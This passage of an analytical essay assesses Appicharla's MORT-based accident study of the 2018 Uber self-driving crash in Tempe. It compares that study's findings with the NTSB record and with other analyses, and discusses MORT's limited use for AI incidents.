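The study combines MORT with three other bodies of work. The first is James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, in which an accident happens when weaknesses in several layers of defence line up. The second is Jens Rasmussen's 1997 framework, which describes how risk is controlled at six levels, from the work itself up to government. The third is research on heuristics and biases, the mental shortcuts people use under uncertainty and the errors these produce. Appicharla obtained permission from the owner of the MORT documentation to add human factors to the tree. He aimed to find the biases at every level that had contributed to the crash.

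He acknowledges that a desk study depends on what the official investigators could collect, and that hindsight can bias it.

### Eight barriers, few of them near the car

The study lists eight barriers that were less than adequate (LTA):

1. The US Department of Transportation's policy on automated vehicles.
2. Federal motor vehicle safety standards.
3. Arizona's oversight of automated vehicle testing.
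4. Rules from the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators.
5. Uber's design rules.
6. The processes of Uber's systems engineering and software safety teams.
7. Training and monitoring of operators.
8. Training and monitoring of road users.

All eight fit MORT's broad idea of a barrier. But only three belonged to Uber, and none is a specific device or person that could have stopped the car that evening. The list leaves out Volvo's emergency braking, Uber's emergency braking and the second operator. Appicharla mentions the missing warning and braking systems later, under technical information.

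Leaving Volvo's braking off the list weakens the analysis because that barrier leads most directly to a management decision. Uber had arranged for the braking to switch off during automated driving, so an investigator would probably mark it "not provided" and then look for a manager who had accepted the gap. A finding that federal policy was inadequate does not lead an investigator to look for that manager.

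### The coded findings

This table translates the study's main codes, which follow the 2009 edition, into those of the 1992 chart.

| Code in the study | Code on the 1992 chart | What Appicharla found |
|---|---|---|
| SA2, stabilisation and restoration | SA2, amelioration | The emergency response was adequate |
| SB1, harmful energy flow | SB1, hazard | The operator did not watch the road, and the design relied on her to do so |
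| SB2, vulnerable people or objects | SB3, target | Herzberg crossed unlawfully, possibly because drugs had impaired her judgement |
| SB3, barriers and controls | SB2, barriers and controls | The eight barriers were inadequate |
| SC1, control of work and process | SC1, controls | Uber had no safety management system, and nobody explained why the software misclassified Herzberg |
| SD1, technical information systems | SD1, technical information systems | Test plans left out independent warning and braking systems |
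| MA3, risk management system | MA3, risk assessment system | Federal safety self-assessments were voluntary, and evaluation of them was inadequate |
| MB1, risk management policy | MB1, goals | State rules on testing varied, with no common standard |
| MB3, risk analysis process | MB3, hazard analysis process | Requirements, automatic controls and the review of human factors were inadequate |

The official record supports most of these findings. One exception is the claim that Uber had prepared no "concept of operations", a document describing how an organisation intends to use its people and technology. Appicharla cites an engineering standard for this, which is evidence that such a document is good practice but not that Uber lacked one. The NTSB reports a similar failing, that Uber had no formal safety plan, but that is a different document.

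Placing the operator's inattention under the hazard (SB1) is also awkward, because the hazard was the moving car and the operator was one of the controls on it. On the 1992 chart, an analyst would trace her inattention to supervision (SD5). The study has no row for supervision, operational readiness, maintenance or inspection. The finding that Uber rarely checked on its operators therefore does not appear separately, although the official investigation treated it as a contributing cause.

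### Did the investigators overlook the classifier?

Appicharla's most distinctive complaint is that the NTSB did not investigate why the learned classifier failed. He writes that the board did not examine the algorithms behind the misclassification, establish whether gaps in the training data had caused it, or ask Uber for this information. To cover this issue, he adds machine-learning algorithms to the chart's question about local knowledge, under technical information.

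The complaint is largely fair of the published report. The NTSB reconstructed every change of classification and explained how each one erased Herzberg's tracking history, but not why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. Uber later told investigators that a September 2018 version of the software, run on a simulation of the crash, classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. The report describes changes to how the software combined sensor data, predicted paths and braked, but does not mention training data. A developer with a similar classifier therefore could not tell from the report whether its own training examples had the same gap. The claim that investigators never asked is harder to accept, because a published report does not list every request they made.

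The missing explanation matters less for the findings about management. The NTSB argued that a system under development is bound to misclassify some objects, so a company testing it on public roads needs other safeguards for when that happens. That argument holds whatever caused the error, and even a complete account of the training data would not explain why Uber had removed so many of the safeguards.

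### Biases inferred from omissions

Appicharla ends many of the study's observations by naming a bias. Appicharla concludes that anchoring led the people involved to underestimate risk, that an independent team of safety assessors showed omission bias by neglecting the learning algorithms, and that state policymakers showed omission bias too.

The evidence for these conclusions is usually an omission, but people also leave things out because they lack time, money, legal authority or a reason to include them. Anchoring is a tendency to stay too close to a first estimate, and the study does not identify the first estimate needed to show it.

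The assessors Appicharla refers to seem to be the consultants Uber hired after the crash. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, their task was to review Uber's safety culture, and they recommended a safety management system, better training and clearer job descriptions. The classifier was outside that task, so they would probably have ignored it whether or not they were biased.

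A finding of bias is a claim about how somebody was thinking, which is much harder to check than whether a written plan existed. An investigator could look for evidence of bias in emails, minutes or interviews. Without such evidence, it would be safer to record the omission and leave its cause blue.

The study's overall conclusion is also too strong in claiming that the NTSB's recommendations do not address risks in the wider social and technical system. The NTSB made six recommendations, only one of them to Uber. The others went to the federal highway safety regulator, the state of Arizona and the association of motor vehicle administrators. Earlier in the study, Appicharla writes that the recommendations implicitly used Rasmussen's framework, which is about that wider system.

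### Where the company's managers went

The study's tables have no entries for policy (MA1), implementation (MA2) or assumed risk (the R branch). MB1's 2009 name includes "policy", but MB1 is part of the risk management system and does not replace MA1.

The gap seems to come from the way Appicharla fitted MORT to Rasmussen's six levels. In his notes, he assigns levels one to four, which include the company and its managers, to the table of barriers and controls. He assigns levels five and six, the regulators and government, to the table of management factors. The MA3 row therefore concerns the federal regulator, and the MB1 row the states. The MB3 row cites the official findings on Uber's oversight of its operators, but the observations beside them are about general matters such as technical standards and the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to save in an unavoidable accident.

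Johnson's M branch covers the management of the organisation that ran the work, so putting regulators there changes what the chart means. An investigator could satisfy the AND gate above that branch without finding anything wrong with Uber's management. The criticism of the regulators is still reasonable, and the NTSB shared much of it, but a company can do little with a chart that attributes its management failures to somebody else.

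### Filling the three boxes for Uber

The public record is good enough to try filling in the missing boxes. The marks below are illustrative and do not come from Appicharla, the NTSB or the MORT literature.

#### Policy (MA1): red

Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan and no document saying who was responsible for assessing risk. It had written rules for operators on phones, seat belts, drugs and driving hours, and a list of company values. The values, which the NTSB reproduces, include "We do the right thing. Period." Such a value doesn't help an engineer decide whether to switch off a car's emergency brakes.

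The red mark is based on the missing plan for assessing risk. The phone policy is a weaker reason for it, although the NTSB criticises Uber for putting the policy in a larger booklet instead of having operators sign it separately. The ban was clear, operators could lose their jobs for breaking it, and posters near their lounge repeated it. This operator had also signed a general promise to follow the rules, so a separate signature might have made little difference to her.

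#### Implementation (MA2): red

The head of operations also served as safety manager, without experience in safety management. One person was therefore responsible both for keeping the cars running and for judging whether they should run. Uber had a technical system safety team, but it is unclear whether it could stop a test.

Uber did not consistently follow some of its own rules. Its policy was to test employees for drugs before hiring, at random and after an accident, but according to the NTSB it never tested this operator, even after the crash. Drugs were not a factor on the operator's part, so the missed testing is evidence of how the company worked but does not help explain the death.

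The failure to check on operators is much more closely linked to the death. Every car had a camera that filmed the operator. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber used the videos to identify 18 operators who had broken the phone rule, and it dismissed nine of them. So managers knew that some operators used their phones, yet supervisors usually watched a video only after somebody reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator involved in the crash.

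Regular checks would not have taken long. The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors. Reviewing ten minutes of video per operator each month would have taken about 42 hours in total, or less than three hours per supervisor. Nobody established whether the operator in the crash had behaved the same way on earlier trips as on her last one. If she had, ten minutes of video would have shown her looking down for more than three minutes.

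#### Assumed risk (R): not shown

Uber made several decisions that removed or weakened a safeguard. Each counts as an assumed risk only if someone with the authority to accept the danger had named and analysed it first.

| Decision | Reason that Uber gave | What the public record does not show |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off Volvo's warning and braking | Radar interference and conflicting brake commands | An estimate of the added risk to pedestrians |
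| Wait one second before emergency braking | False alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres | A comparison of that danger with the danger of braking late |
| Avoid hard braking if it could only soften a crash | None reported | Any analysis |
| Use one operator | A simpler tablet and more cars in use | An assessment of how well one person could stay alert |
| Leave out pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks | None reported | Who knew about the gap and who accepted it |

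The first four were plainly choices, and at least three had a stated reason. But nothing published shows that anyone wrote down an event such as "the software fails to recognise a pedestrian while the operator is looking away", estimated how often it would happen and accepted the risk. These factors therefore stay on the left of the tree, as oversights. Internal documents could still justify moving one of them, though the official finding that Uber's risk assessment was inadequate makes that unlikely.

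Uber could not have argued that the risk from disabling Volvo's system was impossible to eliminate. By December 2018, nine months after the crash, it had changed its radar frequency, worked out with Volvo which system's braking commands should take priority, and resumed testing with Volvo's system switched on. Before the crash, its best argument would have been that these changes would cost too much or take too long, and it would have had to weigh that against the possible deaths.

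Treating the decisions separately is also a problem because most of them depended on the operator as the backup. An engineer could have judged that delayed braking was tolerable because a person was watching, and a manager could have judged that one person was enough because the software was performing well. Each judgement might look sound alone, but on the crash trip the operator was looking away from the road for about a third of the time. A proper acceptance of the risk would have needed to cover the decisions in combination.

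### Two other analyses of the same crash

Macrae also looked beyond the operator, but built his framework from source material instead of starting with a ready-made chart. He collected 48 reports, including official documents, company material and press articles based on interviews with current and former staff. He coded each report for relevant factors, then grouped and compared the codes until they formed a general framework of five kinds of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (concerning what people know) and cultural.

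Macrae's wider sources contain evidence that a MORT investigator would want. New software could go onto public roads without first passing a defined set of track tests, which belongs under operational readiness (SD2). Uber's own review after the crash supports this finding, as it recommended that the company consistently require such tests. Operators and other staff had no power to halt testing over a safety concern, and managers reportedly did not always act on concerns quickly. Both points belong under implementation or supervision. He adds that Uber had disbanded a specialist team that tested the cars in difficult situations, and that some drivers reportedly felt pressure to maximise their mileage. The reports of pressure and slow responses come from journalists, so an investigator should give them less weight than the company's records.

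AcciMap, a third method, comes from Rasmussen's framework. The analyst places contributing factors on levels from government down to equipment and surroundings, then draws arrows to show how one led to another. Read and colleagues (2022), in *Learning lessons for automated vehicle design*, used it to study accidents involving automated vehicles. Appicharla says his results can be compared with theirs, but he does not make the comparison.

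Compared with MORT, an AcciMap has much the same strengths and weaknesses as a CAST diagram. An AcciMap of the Uber crash could have an arrow from Arizona's lack of review of test plans to Uber's decision to use one operator, and another from that decision to the late response. But it would not prompt the analyst to ask who approved the change to one operator.

The three approaches agree on the main point, that the operator's distraction was one part of a larger failure that included Uber's organisation and its regulators. Their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because all three depend heavily on the same federal investigation.

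### What did MORT add?

Appicharla's study adds fairly little to the official findings. Its best contribution is the complaint about the classifier, but that came more from his interest in machine learning than from the MORT chart, which he had to extend to include it. Most of his other well-supported findings repeat the NTSB's.

The boxes he left out are more useful. The NTSB groups Uber's internal failings under "inadequate safety culture" and makes the sensible but broad recommendation that the company finish building a safety management system. MORT separates the lack of a risk plan from the failure to use the cameras, and it requires the analyst to name whoever accepted the loss of each safeguard. This suggests a narrower remedy. Before anyone removes a safeguard from a test vehicle, a named manager should have to sign an analysis of what could happen without it.

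The technical information box (SD1) points to another problem, which the official report describes but does not develop. Uber trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, using motorised dummies for practice. Operators told investigators that they met such pedestrians routinely, and the fleet had driven the crash route about 50,000 times. Yet the software was not designed to allow for them. An investigator using the chart would ask whether the operators' reports reached the engineers and, if so, who decided not to act on them. Neither answer is in the public record.

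For this crash, MORT was useful mainly as a list of questions that are easy to forget. A careful reader could reach the same points from the official report without the chart, and nobody has tested whether a team using the chart does better than a team given only the evidence.

### How many MORT studies of AI are there?

The study of the Uber crash is the only confirmed published MORT study of an accident involving machine learning. There may be others, because companies may have used MORT privately, and a conference paper that applies it to a robot or a medical device might not describe its subject as AI. Still, one study by one author, with much of the management branch applied to regulators, is very little evidence for judging how well the method suits AI.

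The most similar study is Appicharla's 2023 paper on the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, which uses the same hybrid of MORT and the Swiss cheese model. Boeing's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Appicharla reports that the people involved underestimated the risk from MCAS, and he compares the regulator's reliance on Boeing to certify its own work with the voluntary assessments for automated vehicles. The paper is relevant to how organisations manage automation, but MCAS followed fixed rules, so the paper does not show whether MORT can handle a system that learned its behaviour from data.

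Researchers looking for safety methods to use on AI have mostly chosen methods other than MORT. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* examines ten techniques in detail, and MORT is not among them. One of the ten is STPA, a method for finding hazards in advance that rests on the same theory as CAST. Walsh and Schulker chose CAST for their work on AI incidents.

Part of the reason may be that MORT is old and slow, but the shortage of suitable evidence probably matters too. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so.

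A second study of the Uber crash would not face that shortage, because the evidence is already public. An analyst who had not seen Appicharla's tables could use that evidence to colour much of the chart. Comparing the two charts would give the first indication of how much MORT analysts agree about an AI system.
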